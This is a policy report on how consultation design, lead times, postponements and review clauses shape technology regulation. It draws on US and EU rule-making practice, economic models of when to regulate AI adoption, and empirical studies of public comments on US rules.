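# How implementation timing and consultation design affect the quality of technology regulation

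## How a rule is made, when it starts to bind, and what makes it good

Technology regulation consists of the binding rules that governments place on products such as cars, medicines, payment apps and AI systems, and on the firms that make them. Whoever writes a rule has to decide what it requires, whom to consult beforehand and for how long, how much time firms get before they must comply, and how to change the rule if it turns out to be wrong. This report is about the procedural choices, which matter because the same requirement can work or fail depending on when it takes effect and who had a chance to point out its faults.

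### The stages of a rule's life

In this invented example, an agency learns that intruders are taking over internet-connected home cameras because makers ship every unit with the same factory password. The agency decides to require a different password on each camera. The dates below are also invented, but the stages follow the usual order.

| Stage | What happens | The camera rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
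| Preparation | The agency studies the problem and talks to people it chooses | From January 2027 |
| Proposal | The agency publishes a draft | January 2028 |
| Consultation | Outsiders comment on the draft | January to March 2028 |
| Adoption | The agency settles the final text and publishes it | 1 July 2028 |
| Entry into force | The text becomes part of the law | 1 August 2028 |
| Application date | Makers must start to obey | 1 January 2030 |
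| First enforcement | The agency starts to fine offenders | 1 July 2030 |
| Review | The agency checks whether the rule works, then keeps, amends or repeals it | 1 January 2032 |

The lead time is the period between adoption and the application date, here eighteen months. The camera rule enters into force in August 2028, which allows the agency to appoint inspectors and write guidance under it, but makers don't have to do anything until the rule applies in January 2030. (US agencies speak of an "effective date" and sometimes set a later "compliance date".) The six months before the first fines are a grace period, in which the agency does not punish breaches. The duty already binds during this period, so a maker who ignores the rule is breaking the law and may have to answer to customers or courts. A postponement is a later decision to move the application date itself, so makers have no duty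 until the new date.

In this example, five years pass between the start of drafting and the first scheduled check on whether the rule works, and no step in the timetable is unusually slow.

### Notice-and-comment in the United States

US federal agencies make most of their binding rules by notice-and-comment, a procedure that Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1947) describes its purpose as guaranteeing the public an opportunity to take part. The agency publishes a proposed rule, and anyone may send in written data, views or arguments. The agency considers them and issues a final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). It must normally publish the final rule at least 30 days before the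 rule takes effect. An agency may skip the proposal and the comments if it finds good cause, meaning that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (U.S. Code, 2013). If it then invites comments after the rule has taken effect, the rule is called an interim final rule.

Congress set no minimum length for the comment period. Executive orders have treated 60 days as the norm since 1993, but comment periods are usually shorter in practice. *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* (Balla 2011) covers 703 comment periods from notices and proposed rules that agencies published on twelve dates in 2010. The mean was about 39 days and the median 32. Roughly a third ran for about 30 days, a fifth for 60, and a tenth for 14 or fewer. Balla did not record how important each document was, so agencies may well have given major rules the full 60 days and routine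 notices much less.

Balla still recommended against a legal minimum, partly because the fifteen experts he interviewed saw little harm in short periods. Their view is weak support because, as he acknowledged, most of them knew the process as officials or scholars. He also acknowledged that he had not interviewed representatives of regulated firms or of health, safety and environmental groups, the people a short deadline would hurt.

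Some agencies add a second round, called a reply-comment period, in which participants respond to one another. Balla found only seventy documents offering one between January 2008 and January 2011, more than half of them from the Federal Communications Commission. He followed one small case, a change to the fees that broadcasters pay. The first round lasted eight days and drew nine comments. The second lasted another week and drew five, in which participants expressed agreement with each other. One case is too little evidence to judge reply periods by, but it suggests that adding one will not by itself produce a real exchange of evidence.

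Courts have added duties that the short text of the Act does not spell out. In *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, the administrative lawyer Pierce (2015) explained that the proposal must foreshadow the final rule and disclose the data behind it, and that the final statement must answer every well-supported criticism. A large change after the comments arrive therefore puts the whole rule at legal risk, which gives the agency a strong reason to settle the main questions before it publishes anything. Pierce reported that the stage before the proposal takes about twice as long as the stage after it, based on research on the Environmental Protection Agency's standards for toxic air pollutants. He also cited a count of 450 meetings that officials held with interested parties before they proposed the Volcker rule, which limits speculative trading by banks. The length of the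 published comment period is therefore a poor guide to how long an agency consulted, and it does not show whom the agency listened to first.

### The Commission's consultation steps in the European Union

In the EU the European Commission drafts legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, amend and adopt it. Most consultation comes before the draft reaches them. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), a handbook for its own officials, sets these usual lengths:

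- A call for evidence, a document of three or four pages on the problem and the possible responses, stays open for 4 weeks if it stands alone.
- A public consultation, which adds a questionnaire, runs for 12 weeks, or usually 14 over the summer. By default it starts together with the call for evidence and the two share the same 12 weeks.
- Once the Commission has adopted its proposal, the public has 8 weeks to react, and the Commission passes a summary to the Parliament and the Council.
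- Draft delegated and implementing acts, the technical rules that the Commission later makes under a law, get 4 weeks.

After a public consultation closes, the Commission publishes a factual summary, in principle within eight weeks, and later a report on how far it took the various views into account. It does not have to reply to each respondent. American agencies have a stronger obligation, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a well-argued objection to it.

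Participation is also uneven across the steps. The European Commission's *Better regulation* page reports 45,500 contributions to 81 public consultations in 2022, about 560 each. The 144 draft delegated and implementing acts drew 7,500 comments, about 52 each. A few mass campaigns could distort these averages, but a tenfold gap is large. The later stage is also often where the Commission sets the details that engineers will have to build to.

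These lengths are now changing. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a policy paper of 28 April, the European Commission committed to trying to consult the public only once on each initiative. It also allowed itself to cut the 12 weeks by up to six when it runs other consultations on the same initiative. Respondents had complained of long, overlapping and repetitive consultations. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) nevertheless described the change as a move away from evidence in favour of speed. The Commission was still revising the detailed rules in October 2026, according to *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. The report objected that the Commission was setting no balance or registration requirements for targeted consultations, in which officials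 choose whom to invite.

The Commission can also skip steps when it considers a proposal urgent. It did so in 2024 after farmers across Europe protested, sometimes violently, against environmental conditions in EU farm policy. It proposed an amendment on 15 March and the legislators adopted it on 13 May, 59 days later, which is less time than a standard 12-week public consultation takes. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) records that the Commission consulted the four main farming organisations and deliberately left out other interest groups at that stage. The complainants pointed out that the document setting out the evidence appeared more than nine months after the proposal and seven months after the law was adopted. The Commission answered that the protests had left no time, and that the legislators' quick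 and nearly unchanged adoption of the proposal confirmed its judgement.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, found maladministration in this case and two others, partly because the Commission had never defined "urgent". The Commission has since listed its criteria: shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could cover almost anything. The Ombudsman closed the cases in June 2026 but still found the Commission's concrete plans not clear enough (European Ombudsman, *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules*, 2026).

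### The choices open to a rule-maker

Behind both systems lies much the same menu. The first four items concern consultation and the rest concern timing.

- Who is heard. An open call lets in people the agency did not think of. Invitations get detail from those who will have to carry out the rule, at the risk of hearing one side.
- At what stage. Before a draft exists, participants can still change the question. Afterwards they can test the actual wording. The Commission's handbook treats early targeted consultation as no substitute for letting the public see the draft.
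- For how long. A large organisation needs weeks to do research and agree a position, and a small one may need weeks to notice that the consultation exists. Meanwhile the harm continues.
- Whether replies are owed, and to whom: to each respondent, to the public in a summary, or to a court.
- One application date or several. A phased rollout applies the rule to different firms, duties or levels of enforcement on different dates, as the EU AI Act does.
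- A fixed date or a condition. "1 January 2030" lets firms plan. "Twelve months after the technical standard appears" spares them a duty that nobody yet knows how to fulfil, but whoever writes the standard then controls the date. In the EU the relevant document is often a harmonised standard, which gives firms that follow it a presumption of compliance once the Official Journal has cited it.
- A grace period, or a grandfathering clause that exempts products already on the market.
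- A review clause or an expiry clause. The difference lies in what happens if nobody acts: after a missed review the rule stays, and after a missed renewal it lapses.

When the Commission asked for views on its own procedures, a main complaint was that lead times were too short. In the April 2026 paper, the Commission promised realistic deadlines and said it would systematically consider grace periods, grandfathering and gradual phase-in for new legislation, with expiry clauses "where appropriate".

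### What makes a rule good

Compliance is the share of those bound by a rule who do what it requires. Whether the rule achieves its purpose is measured separately, by the change in the harm it was meant to reduce, compared with what would have happened without it. Cost includes what firms, users and the authority spend, and what they give up, such as products that are released late or never. The speed of error correction is the time from when a fault in the rule becomes apparent to when a corrected version applies. The Commission evaluates its laws by effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence and EU added value. Effectiveness roughly matches achievement of purpose, and efficiency roughly matches cost. Compliance and speed of correction are not separate criteria on that list, though for a fast-moving technology, speed of correction may matter as much as any of the listed criteria.

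A rule can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose that by July 2030 every new camera has its own password, at a cost of fifty cents a unit, but intruders have switched to a flaw in the cameras' software and take over as many cameras as before. The rule has failed despite full compliance and a trivial cost. If nobody looks at it again until the scheduled review, the failure will have lasted eighteen months by then. Now suppose instead that passwords were the weak point, and that half the makers ignore the rule, but these are tiny firms with 2 percent of sales. The rule works despite low compliance. A study that counted only compliant firms would wrongly rank the first case above the second.

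The speed of a correction can also mislead. The farm-policy amendment was a very fast correction of rules the Commission had come to think were too burdensome. But the supporting evidence came out after adoption, so neither legislators nor the public could use it to check in advance whether the amendment would fix a mistake or introduce one.

### How researchers isolate the effect of timing

To learn what a rule did, a researcher needs an estimate of what would have happened without it. A natural experiment can provide one when a rule happens to treat similar groups differently. Suppose the camera rule binds large makers in January 2030 and small makers a year later. During 2030, takeovers fall from 10 to 6 per thousand cameras among the large makers and from 12 to 11 among the small. Both groups faced the same intruders and the same news, so the researcher subtracts the small makers' fall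 of 1 from the large makers' fall of 4 and attributes the remaining 3 to the rule. This assumes that takeovers would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. The estimate is wrong if, for instance, intruders who find the large makers' cameras harder to enter turn to the small makers' instead, because the rule then raises takeovers among the small makers.

A selection effect is a difference that comes from who was in each group rather than from the policy. If the agency asks makers to volunteer for an early trial, those with good security teams will probably come forward, and their cameras would have been safer anyway. The same problem affects any simple comparison of long consultations with short ones. Balla's interviewees expected agencies to allow more time for rules that are costly or politically controversial. If they are right, rules with long comment periods will also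 meet more lawsuits and resistance, and a careless reader could conclude that consultation caused them.

Fast technical change makes all of these problems worse, because the facts behind a rule can go out of date while officials are consulting or firms are preparing. Pierce noted that the longer an agency takes between proposal and final rule, the greater the risk that new data will force it to publish a supplementary notice. Moving faster reduces that risk but leaves less time to find mistakes before they become law.

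## Formal models of when to regulate and how long to wait

### Collingridge's dilemma and the option value of waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, regulators could change it cheaply, but they can't foresee which harms it will cause. By the time the harms are clear, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that are easy to correct.

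Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, describes how the later half of the dilemma applies to AI. Because developers concentrate on a few architectures, it may be too late to switch to a less harmful design once a harm is discovered. He cites nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the early choice of technology and the industry kept using it.

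Economists usually analyse whether to regulate early through the option value of waiting, the gain from deciding after new information arrives. Waiting has this value only if it brings new information and the decision is costly to undo. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) applies the idea to legislation, where part of the cost of making a law cannot be recovered even if the law turns out to be useless. According to Fagan and Khan's summary, lawmakers in that model delay when the spending is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is rising over time, and its immediate benefits are small.

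The condition that certainty grows over time is doubtful for AI. Regulators who wait a year can answer some questions about today's models, but by then firms are selling different ones. Greater uncertainty isn't always a reason to wait, either. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models when to adopt a policy that cuts emissions. In the model, greater uncertainty about social and economic costs leads to later adoption on average, but greater uncertainty about that uncertainty leads to earlier adoption.

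Firms can also influence how much a regulator loses by waiting. A study described by Bocconi University compares blocking a project at the outset with allowing it and keeping the option to stop it later. Allowing the project works well if it is easy to reverse. But a firm that expects a later review may deliberately make the project harder to reverse, for example by integrating two platforms quickly after a merger, which strengthens the case for acting at the outset.

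### Temporary laws and planned adaptation

Legislators can delay a law or make it temporary. Posner and Gersen (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argued that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines who gets the benefits and who bears the costs. They saw timing rules as a way to reduce conflicts of interest between legislators and the public, and to improve deliberation. Fagan, in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, builds on the suggestion that lawmakers who would reject a difficult reform if it took effect immediately may accept it if it starts later. A long lead time may therefore reflect what it took to pass the law rather than an estimate of how long firms need.

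Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, argued for laws with an expiry clause where the first decision has a good chance of being wrong. By the renewal date, legislators know at least as much as they did at the start, and usually more. The argument is strongest for newly recognised risks. People tend to overestimate a danger that is recent or vivid, and politicians often can't resist the pressure to act, so a temporary law lets them respond without a long commitment. Gersen also expected lobbyists to be more honest, because legislators who deal with them again at renewal can punish false claims. He compared temporary legislation to venture capital, where investors provide money in stages and can stop at each one.

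The weak point, which Gersen acknowledged, is that legislators may think less carefully about a law because it is temporary. If the first version was right, renewal requires a second round of legislative work and gives opponents a chance to end it. Kysar (2011) replied that expiry clauses don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen's argument establishes that better information could exist at renewal, but somebody still has to collect it and have a reason to use it.

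Planned adaptive regulation is meant to fill that gap. In a 2010 survey of US environmental, health and safety rules, McCray, Oye and Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" only for programmes that both revise rules when relevant knowledge appears and take steps to produce that knowledge. They found few such programmes. The US air quality standards come close to the ideal, since the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science and the standards every five years.

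In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Bennear and Wiener distinguished discretionary adaptation, in which officials review the evidence and decide, from automatic adaptation, in which a formula changes the rule when a measured quantity changes. The camera rule could tighten automatically if takeovers exceeded five per thousand cameras. That would be fast and firms could plan for it, but it would work only for problems the drafters had thought to measure. If intruders started stealing video from the makers' servers instead, the formula would not tighten the rule.

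### Economic models of AI regulation

The word "delay" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Parisi and his co-authors use it to mean leaving a technology unregulated while lawmakers learn. In most of the AI models, it means holding back the technology itself, which requires an early rule.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which would arrive at a random time and leave some of the sectors already using the technology unable to switch back. A sector should switch once the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current chance of a disaster, the chance of being stuck, and the damage that would follow. Society learns just by waiting, since each year without a disaster lowers the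 estimated chance of one.

Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent initial chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to switch away from it, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The best adoption path starts slowly and then accelerates. It reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and after almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

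Faster growth calls for slower adoption in this model because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because the loss from a short delay is small compared with the large later gains. This result depends on damages being large, and in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

These time spans follow from how slowly society learns in the example. One quiet year lowers the chance of a disaster from 20 percent to about 19, and twenty quiet years lower it to about 8. With those numbers, society would learn almost nothing from a pause of a year or two, the length of many lead times. Acemoglu and Lensman say the parameters are hugely uncertain.

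Firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would fix this, but the regulator would need detailed knowledge of the damages. A simpler policy bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free, and some version of it always improves on no regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though it is a temporary ban on risky uses and involves no supervised testing.

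Gans changed the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, wider use of AI in the first period makes a harm more likely to show up then, and nobody learns anything if nobody uses it. Gans works in symbols, but illustrative numbers make the model easier to follow. Suppose that using AI everywhere brings 1 unit of benefit per period, that the harm, if it exists, does 3 units of damage per period, and that second-period results count 0.9 times as much as first-period results. A planner puts the chance of harm at 35 percent. With no prospect of learning, the planner should not adopt AI, because the expected harm of 1.05 per period exceeds the benefit of 1.

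If the planner can learn from use and then withdraw AI, it should adopt everywhere at once. The expected loss in the first period is 0.05. In the second period the planner continues only if AI has proved safe, which is worth 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.585.

If adoption is irreversible, the same planner should start with a little under half of the possible uses. A more optimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 30 percent and would otherwise adopt everywhere, should start with about 60 percent. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for an optimist to adopt more slowly, though even a pessimist may want to adopt a little to learn.

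Gans calls the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning". If researchers can find the harm in a laboratory, there is no need to expose the public to it. But he points out that laboratory tests are bad at detecting harms that depend on how people react, such as students losing motivation or a social media algorithm gradually changing its users' behaviour.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who can run a trial by selling an algorithm to a limited number of users before full release. A larger trial is more likely to produce information. The developer bears only a small part of the harm to others and is more optimistic than society about how large that harm will be.

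This optimism undermines the usual economic remedies. Making developers pay for the damage they cause works if everyone agrees about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. A tax set in advance would have to correct for the developer's private beliefs, and the developer could lower the tax by pretending to be worried. A cap on the number of trial users, followed by approval or withdrawal, doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs, and in the model it produces the best possible outcome. When uncertainty is low, the best policy is immediate release with no trial.

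"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is the one who misjudges the risk, the same policy blocks useful products. The conclusion also depends on the model's assumptions. In an earlier discussion paper under the same title, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the optimum when tests were cheap.

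The model treats irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator permits or forbids each algorithm based on current expectations. This seems too simple, because a trial on a thousand people can inform the decision about everyone else even if the effects on those thousand can't be reversed.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) covered only learning from use. Their *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows learning from use and learning from waiting at the same time. In the later model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can't scale it back. The regulator knows no more than the firm, and may know much less. At each date it caps the scale at the level it would choose itself given what it knows, and it revises the cap as information arrives. If the firm has seen something worrying, it can go slower,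 which in the model never leaves society worse off.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and for a broad class of firm preferences. That guarantee doesn't ensure good average performance. The regulator also has to observe the scale of the technology and adjust the cap immediately, which few agencies could do under the procedures described in the previous section.

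*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds uncertainty about how productive safety research will be during a pause. A ceiling on risk leaves the length of the pause uncertain, and a deadline leaves the remaining risk uncertain. Rule-makers face much the same choice when deciding whether a duty should start on a fixed date or only once a technical standard exists.

### Why the models disagree about delay

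| Model | How society learns | Can it undo a release? | When to release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Only in some sectors | Slowly at first, then faster |
| Gans | By using the technology | Both cases | At once if reversible and not too risky, in part if irreversible |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a limited trial | Yes, in the main model | After a trial if uncertainty is high, otherwise at once |
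| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By using and by waiting | No | Up to a cap that changes with new information |

Most of the disagreement is about whether a harm becomes visible before release and whether anyone can reverse the release afterwards. These are factual questions, and their answers vary by harm. Testers can measure a model's skill at breaking into computer networks before anyone sells it, and nobody can recall its weights once they are public, which are both reasons to delay release. A tutoring app's effect on teenagers' learning only shows up in use, and a school can usually stop using the app, though Acemoglu and Lensman worry that AI in secondary education may be hard to roll back. If this is right, a single timetable for every duty in an AI law is hard to justify.

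None of these models includes a consultation, a lead time or a drafting error. In each one, the rule binds as soon as the regulator decides. The two examples below are much cruder, but they address these omissions directly.

### Acting now or waiting a year

Suppose a rule adopted now has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule does 10 units of harm a year until somebody corrects it. Waiting a year would bring certainty but allow 5 units of harm that the rule would have prevented. If a correction takes T years, the expected harm from acting now is 0.4 × 10 × T, or 4T. This is less than the 5 units from waiting if T is below 1.25 years.

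The 1.25 years run from the date the wrong rule starts to apply, so they include the time taken to notice the fault and fix it. In the camera timetable, the first scheduled review comes two years after the application date. If nobody corrected a mistake before then, acting now would cost at least 8 and waiting would be better. If the agency could find and fix mistakes within six months, the expected cost would be 2. The case for moving early therefore depends heavily on what happens after adoption, which few people discuss when they argue about how long a consultation should last.

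The example assumes that waiting brings certainty. If a year of study only cuts the chance of error from 40 to 20 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 5 + 2T, and acting now is better if T is below 2.5 years. If officials can learn only by applying the rule, waiting achieves nothing and acting now is always better. Gans makes the same point about adopting AI.

Irreversible harm can favor either acting now or waiting. Suppose a wrong rule also does permanent damage of 15, perhaps because it drives small firms out of the market. The expected harm from acting now rises by 6, so waiting is better even if the rule could be corrected instantly. Or suppose the year without a rule carries a 5 percent chance of a permanent harm of 100. The expected harm from waiting is then 10 instead of 5, and acting now is better if a wrong rule can be corrected within two and a half years. If the possible catastrophe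 is large enough, the result depends almost entirely on a small probability that nobody can estimate well.

The example also leaves out the cost of the correction, including what firms spend on adapting twice, and the chance that the correction is a mistake too. To test it, researchers would need a sample of rules chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. They would record how many rules needed substantive correction, how long each correction took from the application date, and what happened in the meantime. Counting only corrected rules would be misleading because it would leave out faulty rules that nobody fixed.

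### Preparing for a date that may move

The second example is about a firm deciding whether to prepare for a rule that may be postponed. Preparing costs 1 million. Being unprepared costs 3 million in fines and lost sales if the rule takes effect on schedule. The firm believes the chance of a postponement is p. If it doesn't prepare, its expected cost is 3 × (1 − p) million, so preparing is cheaper only if p is below two thirds.

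Legislators have already postponed several AI laws, and a firm that sees this will raise its estimate of p. If the estimate starts at one half and the firm updates it by a simple textbook rule, it rises to two thirds after one postponement and three quarters after two. The firm prepares when its estimate is one half, is indifferent at two thirds, and saves 250,000 in expectation by not preparing at three quarters. Each postponement can therefore make firms less likely to prepare for the next deadline, even if the legislature had a good reason for it.

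The two-thirds threshold, however, rests on the strong assumption that an unprepared firm pays nothing if the date moves. If the duties stay the same and the firm will have to prepare next year anyway, it saves only a year's interest by waiting. At 5 percent interest, it should prepare unless it thinks a postponement is at least about 98 percent likely. A postponement that leaves the text unchanged should therefore do little to discourage firms from preparing for the next deadline. Firms have more reason to wait if the postponement also reopens the text, because work done for the old version may be wasted.

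Firms also affect p, which the example treats as given. If most of them are unprepared as the date approaches, enforcing it would cause disruption, so the legislature is more likely to postpone it. Firms' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, with all of them preparing because they expect the date to hold or none preparing because they expect a delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo identify a related problem, in which a firm changes its behaviour to influence the next rule because it knows the regulator can't commit. *Delaying declarations of constitutional invalidity* (Niblett, 2017) describes a similar effect in courts. A court that strikes down a law but delays the ruling's effect can spare people transition costs and wasted investment, but governments then take less care to keep their laws constitutional.

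The firm's calculation does not include irreversible harm. A postponement that saves every firm 1 million may still do more harm than good if the public suffers a permanent loss in the extra year. Postponement may be worthwhile, however, if the original date would have forced firms to build expensive systems to comply with a badly drafted duty.

Low compliance after a postponement wouldn't be enough to confirm the example, because legislators tend to postpone rules that firms already struggle with. A better test would compare similar firms with and without a postponed deadline, and track their spending on preparation through the next deadline. It would also help to ask the firms beforehand how likely they think a postponement is, and to record whether the duties changed along with the date.

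## Studies of public comments and what they change in US rules

In the earlier example of acting now or waiting a year, a new rule had a 40 percent chance of being wrong. Consultation is supposed to lower that chance before the rule binds anyone. US rules are the best place to test this, because researchers can compare the proposal, the comments and the final rule. Most of this research measures how much a rule changed and who got what they asked for. Few researchers have tried to measure whether the change corrected a mistake, which is much harder.

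### How much rules change after the proposal

Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* counts individual obligations, meaning sentences that say what somebody must, must not or may do. Leahey used software to extract them from rules published between 2016 and 2026 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The software split each sentence into an actor, a verb such as "must", an action and an object, then looked for the same combination in the final rule.

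Across 954 pairs of proposed and final rules, 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 were modified, and the final rules contained about 6,700 that matched nothing in the proposals. Only about 0.6 percent of surviving obligations changed in force, for example from "must" to "may". Leahey concludes that notice-and-comment filters obligations more than it edits them line by line.

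As he acknowledges, a rule's wording can disappear while the duty stays. Suppose the proposed camera rule reads "The manufacturer must assign a unique password to each camera", and the final rule reads "No person may sell a camera that shares its password with another unit". The actor, the verb, the action and the object are all different, so the software would probably record one lost obligation and one new one, even though makers would still have to do the same thing. The software could also miss a real change. If the agency keeps the sentence but redefines "camera" to exclude baby monitors, the obligation covers fewer products even though its wording is the same.

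By his counts, if all 6,700 new obligations were old ones reworded, the share that survived would rise from about one third to about two thirds. About 7,000 obligations would still be missing, though drafters may have merged several into one sentence, or finished only part of a proposal and left the rest for later. The true share could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range. Checking the final rules for the substance of a few hundred of the missing sentences could narrow it.

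Leahey's figures also don't show that comments caused the changes. White House reviewers and court rulings can change a rule between the proposal and the final version, and the presidency changed hands three times during the period he sampled. Survival rates vary between agencies, from about 57 percent at the Treasury to 19 percent at the Interior Department. A high rate might mean that an agency drafts its proposals carefully, or that it ignores comments.

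Older studies, in which researchers read a few rules closely, suggest that comments rarely change a rule's central policy. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) reviews several of them. In case studies from 1998, the political scientist Marissa Golden found only one rule in which comments had led to such a change. West interviewed officials about 42 rules and concluded that officials avoid fundamental changes, partly because of the work already done and partly because a big change may require another round of comments. However, 49 of 52 agency offices told Congress's auditors that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Officials have a reason to say so, but the findings are compatible, because an agency can drop half the sentences in a rule and keep its central idea.

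### Whose requests succeed

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined forty rules that had attracted little public attention, ten from each of four agencies. Business interests submitted 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups 6 percent. Yackee and Yackee concluded that agencies change rules in the direction business commenters ask for.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found a larger imbalance in ninety rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from particular industries. Industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule, or 81 percent of the total, while public interest groups sent an average of 2.4 and took part in fewer than half of the rules. Law students coded the EPA's own account of the significant comments and its responses. The average rule had 22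 significant issues, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments (a correlation of 0.56), but it also rose with the number from public interest groups, who presumably weren't asking for weaker rules. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that industry won by sending more comments. Long and complicated rules may attract more comments of every kind and need more changes. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected pressure. The coders' agreement on some measures was well below the usual standard of 0.75, and it fell to 0.36 on changes that favoured the public interest side. They also couldn't reliably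 tell large changes from small ones, so the 83 percent figure counts every change equally.

The legal risk of large late changes also favours cuts, because deleting a proposed requirement rarely surprises anyone, while adding one may. Requiring fair notice may therefore make it easier to weaken a rule than to strengthen it at the comment stage, even if officials have no sympathy for industry. However, the 6,700 new obligations in Leahey's sample suggest that agencies still add many requirements despite this risk.

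*Deliberative Rulemaking* covers 125 rules from the early 1980s to 2009. They come from three programmes: EPA rules that made manufacturers test chemicals, workplace standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and broadcasting rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Wagner, West and their co-authors counted every contact in each rule's docket, the official file of letters, meetings and comments.

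| | EPA chemical tests | OSHA workplace standards | FCC broadcasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Recorded contacts before the proposal | 55% | 21% | 9% |
| During the comment stage | 16% | 68% | 38% |
| After it | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| Comments from industry | 89% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean number of issues per rule | 13 | 45 | 8 |

Industry faced almost no opposition at the EPA, and in 38 rules competing groups did not disagree on any issue. The agency still rejected industry's requests about twice as often as it accepted them. Of the changes whose direction the coders could identify, 91 percent weakened the rule, which is unsurprising if nearly all commenters wanted a weaker rule.

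Of the three agencies, OSHA provides the most interesting evidence that the larger side does not always win. Industry sent two thirds of the comments, yet 51 percent of the changes made the rules stricter and 42 percent made them less strict. At least one labour group commented on 87 percent of the rules, and academics took part more than at the other agencies. Among the comments it mentioned in its formaldehyde and asbestos rules, OSHA accepted those from academics and non-profit groups several times as often as it rejected them, while it accepted and rejected industry comments about equally often. The presence of one capable opponent may matter more than equal numbers, though OSHA's legal duty to protect workers could explain the same pattern.

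Resources still affect who can be that opponent. Public interest groups took no part at any stage in 31 of the 38 EPA test rules. The rules were technical, cost industry little and didn't interest newspapers, so a group with a small staff had good reasons to work on other things.

Richer organisations seem to use their money to provide information more than to make threats when they comment on proposed rules. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) coded 300 comments from organised interests on thirty financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Eighty percent contained only information, such as data, predicted consequences or a group's preferences. Threats to sue or to involve Congress were rare, and richer organisations were no more likely to make them than poorer ones. This counts against the view that commenting is mostly bargaining before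 a lawsuit. However, an experienced agency lawyer can recognise a commenter who might sue without an explicit threat, and Libgober and Rashin warn that courts and Congress may defer more to financial regulators than to other regulators.

### Contact before the proposal

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared notice-and-comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised performance of something that happens elsewhere. The air-toxics dockets show that most contact did take place elsewhere, before the proposals were published. The EPA recorded an average of 178 contacts with outside parties before publishing each proposal. Industry accounted for 84 informal contacts, such as meetings, calls and letters, and 86 written exchanges in response to formal information requests. State regulators averaged nine contacts per proposal, and public interest groups averaged 0.7.

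The EPA needs some of this industry involvement. The law required it to base these limits on the best equipment already in use, and factory operators know that equipment best. One official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that without industry's help the agency would be "writing rules that are ridiculous". In the chemical-testing programme, a career official likewise said that companies knew far more about the chemicals they had developed than the EPA's own toxicologists did.

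Early contact can leave an agency with only one account of what is feasible. While OSHA was considering an emergency standard for formaldehyde, a senior official met an industry lawyer every month. Union representatives asked for meetings several times and got no reply. None of the industry meetings appears in OSHA's docket index, so low figures for early contact can reflect poor records. The EPA's figures are higher partly because it has had an internal policy since 1983 of logging such contacts.

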